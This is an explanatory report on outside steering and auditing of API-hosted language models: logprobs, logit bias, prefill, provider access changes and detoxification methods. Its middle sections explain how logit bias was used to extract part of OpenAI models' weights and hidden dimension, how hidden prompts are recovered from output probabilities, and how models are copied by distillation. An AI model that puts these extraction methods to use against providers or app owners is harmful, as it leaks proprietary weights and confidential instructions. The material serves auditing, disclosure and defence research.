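# Making API-Hosted Language Models Safer from Outside: What Output Probabilities and Sampled Text Allow

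## What can an outsider see and change in a hosted language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run most of the strongest models on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that takes text from a customer's program and returns text. The provider keeps the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the intermediate results the model computes while producing each token.

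A developer who builds a product, such as a homework helper, on a hosted language model wants to keep it from insulting users or giving them dangerous content. Retraining the model is often impractical. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, but Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) object in *BBox-Adapter* that the customer sees little of the process, must upload data that may be confidential, and pays much more than for ordinary use.

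An outside auditor tests the model for a regulator, a client or the public, to keep a harmful system from passing as safe. The system might discriminate, leak private data, or be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. The provider shares some of these concerns and also worries that outsiders will copy the model or learn its secrets. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) want auditors to see much more than they do now, so they also propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

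Developers and auditors may also be querying more than the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study such filters separately from the model.

### From scores to words

At each step the model produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total, so that everything adds up to 1. For token i with logit zᵢ,

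p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit e times as likely as the other.

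APIs that report probabilities report them as logarithms, called logprobs. In the example these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each exactly 2.41 below the matching logit. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a complete list of logprobs works as well as a complete list of logits for any method that adds or subtracts scores. This isn't true of an incomplete list, because the missing tokens' scores can't be determined from it.

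Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. Every logit is first divided by a setting called temperature, before the softmax. The toy probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and a more even 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Near temperature zero, sampling almost always picks the top token, and always picking it is called greedy decoding. Many experiments also exclude the least likely tokens, because a model's estimates for them are unreliable. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some total, often 0.9. In the toy case the first two tokens add up to 0.91, so the third is never sampled.

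### Reading, changing and continuing

An API can grant a caller three separate powers over this process, and discussions of "logit access" often run them together.

*Reading* a hosted model means seeing its output probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log probability (logprob) of each token in the answer, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at that position.

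*Changing* means altering the probabilities before the provider's software samples a token. The usual tool is logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the caller attaches to chosen tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, the software adds the bias to the logits, and a value of −100 should ban the token. Banning the first token in the toy example leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The caller can do this without seeing the probabilities.

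Such bans are crude because they apply to tokens rather than words. An OpenAI help page shows that discouraging the word "time" requires biasing two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. Even then, the word can appear capitalized or split into smaller tokens. Biasing a piece of a word can also affect other words that share it. The model may replace a banned word with a synonym. When the page's example suppresses "pot" in a sentence about making soup, the model might write "saucepan" instead. Similarly, a model barred from using one insult might use another.

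*Continuing*, commonly called prefill, means supplying the start of the model's answer and having the model go on from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that developers can use this to skip a preamble or force a particular format. Pasting half an answer into the user's message is different, because the model then starts a new reply.

A model that offers one kind of access may not offer another. Geng, Döner and colleagues (2024) distinguish "read access" from "write access" in *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access*, and tabulate both for the models they used. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 offered logit bias and the top five probabilities, while Claude 2.1 offered neither. Providers also change which settings they allow. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprob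 and temperature settings whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Claude Fable 5.2 now returns an error when given a prefill.

The distinction matters most for token-by-token steering, which adjusts each word choice as the answer grows. Suppose a developer runs a small local model that scores how strongly each candidate token leads towards abuse. The developer's program sends the prompt to the hosted model and reads the probabilities for the next token. It lowers the probabilities of risky candidates, draws a token from the adjusted distribution, and adds it to the answer. Then it sends the prompt and the unfinished answer to the hosted model to get the next set of probabilities.

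That loop uses reading at every step and continuing at every step after the first. It does not need logit bias, because the developer's own program does the sampling. The program needs reading to get the probabilities it reweights, and it needs continuing to steer more than one token, because otherwise the hosted model cannot continue from the token the program chose.

Researchers have worked in both situations. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered whole passages from GPT-3 Ada when OpenAI's API returned the top 100 logprobs at each step. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried a closely related formula on GPT-3.5. The API returned only the top five logprobs and always began a new turn of conversation, so they restricted the experiment to multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter from A to D.

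A developer who cannot read a model's output probabilities can sometimes use logit bias instead. The bias normally stays fixed for the whole answer, so it is useful for little more than banning a list of words. But a program can request one token at a time and compute a new bias before each request. Geng and colleagues discuss this as a way to enforce a grammar and judge it far too expensive. The method still requires an API that can continue a partial answer, and the developer changes the probabilities without seeing them.

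Any loop that generates one token per call is expensive, because each call sends the prompt and everything written so far. For a 500-token answer to a 200-token prompt, the program makes 500 calls and sends about 225,000 tokens, while an ordinary request sends 200. The number of answer tokens resent grows with the square of the answer's length.

### Levels of access

Besides the text and the probabilities, a model has internal numbers. It first replaces each prompt token with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the token. Successive layers then transform these lists into hidden states, and the model computes its logits from the last of these. Someone who also has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to any number inside the model would change the output.

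| Level | What the caller gets | What becomes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Sampled answers | Filtering, rewriting, choosing among several answers |
| Top-k logprobs | The k likeliest next tokens, with probabilities | Reweighting those k tokens; reading signs of uncertainty |
| Full distribution | A probability for every token | Promoting a token that the model ranked very low |
| Input embeddings | The right to submit vectors in place of tokens | Shifting a prompt by amounts too small to change its wording |
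| Hidden states | The vectors at each layer and position | Finding internal traces of toxicity and pushing against them |
| Weights and gradients | The whole model | Retraining, gradient-guided attacks, full study of the mechanism |

Top-k access shows a caller far fewer tokens than the full distribution does. GPT-2, an open model from 2019 used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a caller who gets the top five sees about one ten-thousandth of it. Those five may hold most of the probability, but a steering method sometimes needs a token from far down the list, such as the first word of a refusal.

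The table runs from the surface of the model inwards, but each level does not always include the ones above it. For example, an interface could accept embeddings and return only text. A provider can add logit bias and prefill to any of the upper levels. Auditors can also ask for what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers material that is not in the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

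Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query a system and see its outputs, because this yields concrete evidence about that particular system and the answers are faithful to how it behaves in use. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that queries are useful, but they argue that the space of possible inputs is far too large to search by trial, so rare failures and planted backdoors escape the usual test sets. By their account, sampling probabilities allow one further class of attack, in which the probabilities guide the search for a harmful prompt, while interpretability work and fine-tuning need much deeper access.

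### What "black-box" means from one paper to the next

The term "black box", which most of the literature uses for hosted models, is a poor guide to whether a method will run on one.

Proxy-tuning, the method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, works on "black-box LMs" according to its abstract, but its formula requires logits for the entire vocabulary. Sun and colleagues therefore call it "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for models that return text without probabilities. TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), is also described as black-box. It needs no logits, gradients or weights, but it adjusts the prompt's embeddings until a toxicity scorer rates the output lower, and hosted text APIs do not normally accept embeddings. Casper and colleagues would call both methods grey-box, a category that for them includes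 access to sampling probabilities, input embeddings and even the activity of single neurons.

So a developer who reads "black-box" in two abstracts and tries both methods on GPT-6 Astra will find that neither runs there, for unrelated reasons. Classifying models by name is also unreliable. Sun and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that GPT-3.5 gave no output probabilities, at about the time the proxy-tuning experiments were using its top five. Timing probably explains the discrepancy, since OpenAI's guide to the setting that returns these probabilities dates from December 2023. Plain descriptions of access (text only, top-five logprobs, prefill or no prefill) are more reliable than labels like "black-box".

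### How researchers measure toxicity and fluency

Much of the evidence about steering from outside comes from one task, detoxification. Saglam and Kalogerias define its aim as lowering the expected toxicity of the text a model writes while preserving its quality. Without the quality condition, a model that always returned empty text would meet the aim.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard test. It takes 100,000 sentences from English web pages, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity, and uses the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The scorer's makers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to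 drive people out of a discussion. They calibrated the score so that 0.5 means the text is as likely to be toxic as not. The scorer has known biases against text that mentions minorities.

Two numbers summarise the scores. *Average maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the small version of GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures rose to 0.75 and 0.88. The much larger GPT-3 did no better on the non-toxic prompts, with 0.52 and 0.50.

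GPT-2 can have a toxicity probability of 0.48 even if much less than half of its text is toxic. With 25 tries per prompt, a 2.6 percent chance of toxic text on each try is enough, if all prompts carry the same risk (1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48). Prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate is higher than 2.6 percent, but both measures still track the worst case. They therefore suit a developer whose product will answer the same kind of request thousands of times.

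Gehman and colleagues also used the test to measure the effect of a fixed ban on words. They set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero, much as a logit bias of −100 would. This lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43. Evidently most of the toxic continuations either did not depend on the listed words or used substitutes for them.

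For fluency, researchers use *perplexity*. A second, usually larger, model reads the continuation and assigns a probability to each of its n tokens given the tokens before it; perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logprob:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the reading model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers take as a sign of fluency. Predictable text can be dull or repetitive, so *DExperts* also reports the number of distinct phrases among the 25 continuations.

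These figures can be used to compare methods only when the set-up is the same. In the *DExperts* experiments, Liu and colleagues (2021) sampled 25 continuations with a nucleus of 0.9 and found a perplexity of 25.45 for GPT-2 Large without steering. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested the same model on 1,199 especially provoking prompts, with three continuations each at temperature 0.1, and found 4.13. The second figure is much lower because a model at temperature 0.1 rarely leaves its most likely tokens, and a larger model of the same family assigns the resulting text high probability.

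## What do commercial APIs expose today, and why do they hold back the rest?

As of early December 2026, customers of the strongest hosted models receive text and have almost no control over how the provider's software picks each token. Some of OpenAI's cheaper models can still return token probabilities if the customer turns off reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users much more access and control.

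The table shows how access has changed. "Reasoning off" refers to a setting on OpenAI's newer models, and a dash means a setting's status is unclear.

| Provider and model | Logprobs | Logit bias | Prefill | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-3 (2021) | Top 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (from December 2023) | Top 5, later top 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | — | No | No |
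| OpenAI GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | With reasoning off | — | No | With reasoning off |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | — | No | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) | With reasoning off | — | No | With reasoning off |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Probably not | — | No | Probably not |
| Google PaLM 2 (early 2024) | Top 5 | Yes | — | Yes |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Yes | — | — | Yes |
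| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (2026) | No | — | — | Google advises the default |
| Anthropic Claude 2.1 (early 2024) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 (2026) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Open-weight model on the developer's own server | Up to the whole vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### OpenAI: from 100 probabilities to none

GPT-3 continued any text it received, so a customer could write the start of an answer and have the model continue from there. When Liu, Sap and colleagues ran their *DExperts* experiments, the API returned the top 100 logprobs at each step. OpenAI later lowered the limit to five. In 2023 it also stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer. Together, the two had let a caller submit any passage and read the probability the model assigned to each token.

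The chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached the API in early 2023 without logprobs, and OpenAI added them for the top five tokens that December. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the chat interface, now lists a limit of 20 per position. The page still describes logit bias, but says that support for settings varies between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. It also describes a "prediction" setting that looks like prefill but doesn't make the model write the supplied text. The customer submits text that the answer will probably contain, and the reply arrives faster wherever the model writes the same words.

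OpenAI restricted its reasoning models more than its earlier ones. The first, o1, accepted neither logprobs nor a custom temperature in 2024. The same restrictions applied to GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a request to GPT-5 that includes temperature, logprobs or the nucleus-sampling setting raises an error.

Access then partly returned. OpenAI lets customers choose a level of "reasoning effort". Its *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-5.1 added a level called "none" in November 2025 and made it the default. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also defaulted to "none" and accepted all three settings at that level, but rejected them with an error at any higher level. The default changed to "medium" with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* confirms that the GPT-5.6 family still offers "none".

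GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, has no "none" reasoning level, so its users cannot get logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, allows "none", but its successor GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, does not. GPT-6.1 Terra and the very cheap GPT-6 Luna allow "none" too, so OpenAI still allows logprobs on both with reasoning off. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is indirect. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry that draws on OpenAI's model page, gives a release date of November 17 and reports that the API rejects "none". If logprobs still require "none", the newest Astra does not return them either.

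A developer who wants probabilities from OpenAI must therefore give up hidden reasoning, and usually the best model as well. As a partial remedy for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, OpenAI suggests prompting the model to think carefully and outline its steps in the answer. Those steps are ordinary output, so the logprobs cover them too.

The documents also overstate what customers could get in practice. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, participants compared several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for the top five tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the top one, but asking for two or more produced a server error. One participant later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, while the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This seems more likely to be a bug than a policy, since a deliberate ban would normally produce a message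 saying that the model doesn't support logprobs. Either way, a steering program that needs several candidates at each step can't get them when the request fails.

OpenAI is also retiring older models. It set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers used in many of the experiments on hosted models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain listed without a shutdown date.

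### Google, Anthropic and the hosts of open models

Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return logprobs through either Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's other route to Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or intentional. The reply was "WAI", short for working as intended, and "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and left open whether Gemini 4 will return them.

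Anthropic has never offered logprobs or logit bias for Claude. It did offer prefill, but has now removed it from its main models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a prefilled answer returns an error on these models, as it already did on Fable 5, and developers should instead put instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a user's messages. Fable 5.2 also rejects prefill.

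Fable 5.1 also rejects forced tool choice. A tool is a function in the developer's program, such as one that records a summary, that the model can call by writing its inputs in a set format. Fable 5 let the developer require a particular call, so every answer had to arrive in that format. On Fable 5.1, the developer can only name the tool in the instructions, and the model decides whether to call it. A "strict" setting still guarantees that the inputs have the right format if the model makes the call.

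The new models also limit what a caller can do with Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the developer sends back with the next message. Fable 5.1 accepts its own blocks only in the conversation that produced them, and older Claude models can't read them. This removes another way for a caller to make the model continue from an altered history.

Companies have added ready-made controls while removing low-level ones. OpenAI lets developers attach a schema, a formal description of the allowed output format, which the model always follows. Since June 2026, according to the OpenAI changelog, a request can also return moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer. These controls meet many everyday needs, but the provider decides what the scores measure.

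Developers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid most of these limits. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, returns up to 20 logprobs per position by default, and whoever runs the server can raise that limit to the whole vocabulary. Commercial hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI return shorter lists and accept logit bias. An API may withhold logprobs even when the model's weights are public. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and sells API access to them, but in 2025 the guide to its reasoning model listed logprobs as unsupported, and requesting them produced an error.

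### Why logits give away part of the model

One reason to withhold probabilities is mathematical. The last step inside a language model turns the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. It does so with a single matrix multiplication:

z = W h

Here z is the list of V logits and W is a matrix with V rows and d columns, so each token has its own row of d weights. V is much larger than d. For example, the small version of GPT-2 has V = 50,257 and d = 768.

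Every logit list the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits 2, 1 and 3. The hidden state (0, 4) gives 0, 4 and 4, and (5, −1) gives 5, −1 and 4. The third logit is always the sum of the other two. An outsider who sees only the logits can spot this rule and infer that the hidden state has two numbers.

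The same reasoning works at full size. Suppose the outsider collects complete logit lists for n different prompts, with n larger than d, and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. Then

Z = W H

where H holds the n hidden states. A product of this kind has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its columns are independent and the rest are mixtures of them. With varied prompts the rank is normally exactly d. Real measurements contain rounding errors, so researchers use a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks Z into independent directions and measures the strength of each. The strengths drop sharply after the first d, and counting the strong ones gives the model's hidden dimension.

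The strong directions also span the same space as the columns of W. They give the outsider a matrix W̃ = W G, where G is some unknown d-by-d matrix that has an inverse. No amount of further data of this kind can remove G, because

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

and both sides produce identical logits. If someone doubled the first number in every hidden state and halved the first column of W, no output would change. This is what researchers mean when they say that logits reveal W "up to a linear change of coordinates".

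Once the outsider has W̃, they can solve any new complete list of logits for h̃ = G⁻¹ h, the model's final hidden state in the new coordinates. For many purposes, complete logits are therefore as useful as access to the last hidden state, though they don't reveal the earlier layers. For example, a linear classifier scores a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. For every such classifier on h, there is another on h̃ that gives exactly the same scores, so an auditor who trains a classifier on h̃ loses no expressive power.

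Returning logprobs instead of logits gives little protection, because at each position the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting one chosen token's logprob from all the others cancels that constant, and the remaining differences again depend on only d hidden numbers.

### What researchers extracted from OpenAI and Google

An API that returns five logprobs seems safe from this argument, because it never returns a complete list. In early 2024, logit bias provided a way round. Let R be the model's favourite token and i a token far down the list. The caller adds a large bias B to token i, which lifts it into the top five, and reads both logprobs. Since only token i received the bias,

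zᵢ − z_R = logprob(i) − logprob(R) − B

In the previous section's example, adding a bias of 10 to the last token changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 1 and 10. The reported gap between the last token and the first is then 8, and subtracting the bias gives the true gap of −2. Each call can measure four new tokens alongside R, so a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 cheap calls.

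Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this route and more efficient variants in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix, up to a change of coordinates, of two small OpenAI models, Ada (hidden dimension 1,024) and Babbage (2,048). They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's full matrix would cost under $2,000, but did not do it. Finding the dimension is cheaper because it needs only logits for slightly more than d tokens on slightly more than d prompts, whereas the matrix needs a value for every token in the vocabulary.

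The team told the affected companies before publishing, got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs customers see, so the formula above no longer works. The paper also discusses removing logit bias, adding noise to the outputs, and limiting how many biased requests a customer can make. Carlini and colleagues show that a slower attack is possible with logit bias and no logprobs, because a caller can search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely.

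*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reached similar results. It did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, about 4,096, obtained for under $1,000. Open models of that width usually had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than most people assumed for GPT-3.5. Inferring size from width is shaky, since a model that switches between several specialised blocks could be much larger at the same width. Still, the estimate shows how a competitor can learn something about a product's size and running costs from one number.

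Finlayson and colleagues also showed that a caller who has W̃ can rebuild a complete distribution from roughly d of its values. For GPT-3.5, this means measuring about 4,000 tokens instead of 100,000. They see this partly as a benefit, because customers could use the same mathematics to check which model a provider is serving.

In GPT-3, with a hidden dimension of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257, W has about 620 million entries, or 0.35 percent of the model's 175 billion parameters. An attacker who recovered only W could not run a copy of the model. The attack matters more because it proved that an ordinary API could leak exact weights, which most people had not expected, and because it may be a first step towards recovering the layers beneath.

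### Recovering a hidden prompt

Probabilities also carry information about the text that came before them. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token distributions that Llama 2 7B, an open model, produced after them. It recovered 27 percent of the test prompts word for word, and many of its other guesses were close. Where an API gives only the top few probabilities, the researchers recovered the rest by searching with logit bias.

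*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by reading the distributions from many successive steps of an answer, because a clue missing at the first token may appear at the tenth. Feeding dozens of complete distributions into a model would be unwieldy, but the rank argument shows that each one can be compressed to about d numbers without loss. Exact recovery rose to between 2 and 3.5 times the earlier rates, and from 17 to 60 percent on one test set. An inverter trained on 16 steps did even better when given 32.

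A customer who calls an API directly already knows the prompt, so this attack matters only when someone else has written part of the input. A company might build a chatbot around a confidential system prompt and pass the logprobs on to its users, or a provider might insert its own hidden instructions. These cases are real but fairly narrow, and removing logprobs doesn't fully protect the hidden text. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to recover prompts from ordinary sampled answers.

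### Copying a model from its answers

Competitors can also use a model's outputs as training data for their own. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described the standard version, distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities by minimising

−Σᵢ p_teacher(i) log p_student(i)

at each position. If the teacher gives three candidates probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the student learns all three numbers from a single example. With text alone, it sees one sampled token and would need many samples from the same position to learn the same thing. Hiding probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, by an amount that depends on the task.

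Holding back the rest doesn't prevent copying. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford bought 52,000 sample answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and trained a small open model on them for less than $100. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the copy about as often as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that such copies picked up the original's confident style and did well with human raters, but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy and other abilities that the training examples didn't cover. More and better examples would narrow that gap, and a worked-out chain of reasoning gives a copy much more to learn from than a bare answer.

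Safety gives providers a further reason for caution, since access to a model's probabilities can also be used to weaken its safety training.

### Which of these reasons have the providers given?

The clearest example of providers restricting their APIs is the change OpenAI and Google made in early 2024 in response to work by Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI's change fits that explanation, because users could still use either logit bias or logprobs on its own.

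OpenAI has said publicly that it withholds some information about its models for competitive reasons. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size and architecture because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". When it launched o1 in 2024, its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Its terms of use also forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Although none of these statements is about logprobs, they make it reasonable to suppose that the same concerns apply.

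Google gives a technical reason for keeping temperature at its default of 1.0. Its Gemini 3 guide, which strongly recommends that setting, warns that lower values can make the model loop or perform worse on hard reasoning tasks.

The recent withdrawals came with much less explanation. The forum reply on Gemini 3.x confirms only that the change is deliberate. Anthropic gives developers a substitute for prefill without explaining why it withdrew prefill. OpenAI lists which settings work at each reasoning level and suggests others to adjust instead, such as answer length.

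Reasoning itself probably explains a good deal. When a model reasons first, the logprobs of its answer depend on the particular chain of reasoning it happened to write. The overall chance of an answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_r p(r | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, r)

where r is one chain. An API call could report only the last factor, for one r. If the hidden reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model will then write B with a probability close to 1, even if a second attempt would have ended with C. A customer who took that number as a measure of confidence would be badly misled.

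A provider that hides its model's reasoning to prevent copying may also have a reason to hide the visible answer's probabilities. The reasoning comes before the answer, as a hidden system prompt does, so the probabilities carry information about it. This motive is an inference from the work on prompt recovery, and OpenAI's guides don't mention it.

Anthropic's case seems partly similar. Its 2025 documentation for "extended thinking", an optional reasoning mode, already ruled out prefill, forced tool calls and changes to temperature while the mode was on. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1, so the same rule would explain the loss of prefill and suggests that temperature is fixed too. The rule can't fully explain the loss of forced tool calls, because Fable 5 accepted them even though its thinking was also always on.

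The pattern across models is evidence against the rank argument as the main motive today. Twenty logprobs that logit bias cannot influence reveal far too little of each list for the cheap attack, so a provider worried only about its final matrix could keep offering them. OpenAI still offers logprobs on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off, although the same mathematics applies to their final matrices as to Astra's. DeepSeek had no weights to protect and expressly allowed others to train on its reasoning model's outputs, yet it refused logprobs too. The most likely explanation, at least for DeepSeek, is that logprobs didn't fit a reasoning model or weren't worth the engineering. Google's motives are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason and did return logprobs, but customers can also switch its reasoning off, so it is weak evidence on whether reasoning and logprobs are compatible.

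## How can next-token probabilities alone steer text away from toxicity?

Early work on steering changed the model's internal state. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that pairs GPT-2 with a small classifier. The classifier reads GPT-2's hidden states and estimates how likely the text is to have a wanted attribute, such as a positive tone or an absence of insults. Before each new token, PPLM uses a gradient to slightly change the model's stored results for earlier tokens so that this estimate rises. It repeats this 3 to 10 times, and then the model computes its next-token distribution. A further term keeps the output close to GPT-2's ordinary predictions, because raising the classifier score alone soon produces nonsense.

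PPLM's classifier can have 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model, and GPT-2 doesn't need retraining. But PPLM is slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed it at 3.1 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which takes 0.06 seconds on its own. PPLM also can't run through a hosted API, because customers can't compute gradients or overwrite the model's stored results.

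### Bayes' rule at the output

The same goal can be reached with output probabilities. Let c be the text so far, x a candidate for the next token, and a the statement that the finished text has the wanted attribute, for example that it isn't toxic. There are two ways to write the probability that x comes next and the text ends up with the attribute:

p(x | c) × p(a | c, x) = p(a | c) × p(x | c, a)

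Dividing both sides by p(a | c) gives Bayes' rule for one token:

p(x | c, a) = p(x | c) × p(a | c, x) / p(a | c)

The divisor is the same for every candidate, so a program can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p(x | c, a) ∝ p(x | c) × p(a | c, x)

Here p(x | c) is the ordinary next-token probability, which some APIs report. The other factor, the attribute probability p(a | c, x), is the chance that the text will have the desired attribute if x comes next. A developer can estimate it with separate software.

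Suppose three candidate tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and attribute probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02, which rescale to about 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03. The risky third token drops from one draw in five to about one in 37. Many methods steer harder by raising the attribute probability to a power. Cubing it here would leave the risky token with a probability of about 0.0003. This departs from Bayes' rule, but it can compensate for an attribute estimate that separates safe and risky tokens too weakly.

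Steering this way requires an API that returns next-token probabilities and lets the caller continue a partial answer. The methods below differ mainly in how they get the attribute probability.

### Where the attribute probability comes from

A classifier can score each candidate token by reading it together with the text so far. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) works this way. According to Liu and colleagues, FUDGE trains its classifier on unfinished sequences to predict whether a given attribute will hold later on. Each candidate needs its own run of the classifier, so scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take 50,257 runs for every token written. In practice, a program scores only a shortlist of candidates.

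**A language model with two modes.** Krause and colleagues found a way round this cost with GeDi. They trained a small language model on labelled text, with the label placed at the start of each example, so the model can predict text in a "toxic" mode or a "non-toxic" mode. One run in each mode gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

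p(a | c, x) = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋)

where P₊ is the probability of the whole text, including x, in the wanted mode and P₋ is its probability in the unwanted mode. Two runs replace tens of thousands. In practice GeDi also adjusts these probabilities for the length of the text, and it drops candidates with a low attribute probability.

Comparing the two modes also cancels out what they have in common. A GeDi trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability in both modes, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays near 1 and the steered text doesn't drift towards films. The same small model tended to turn every prompt into a film review when it generated text directly.

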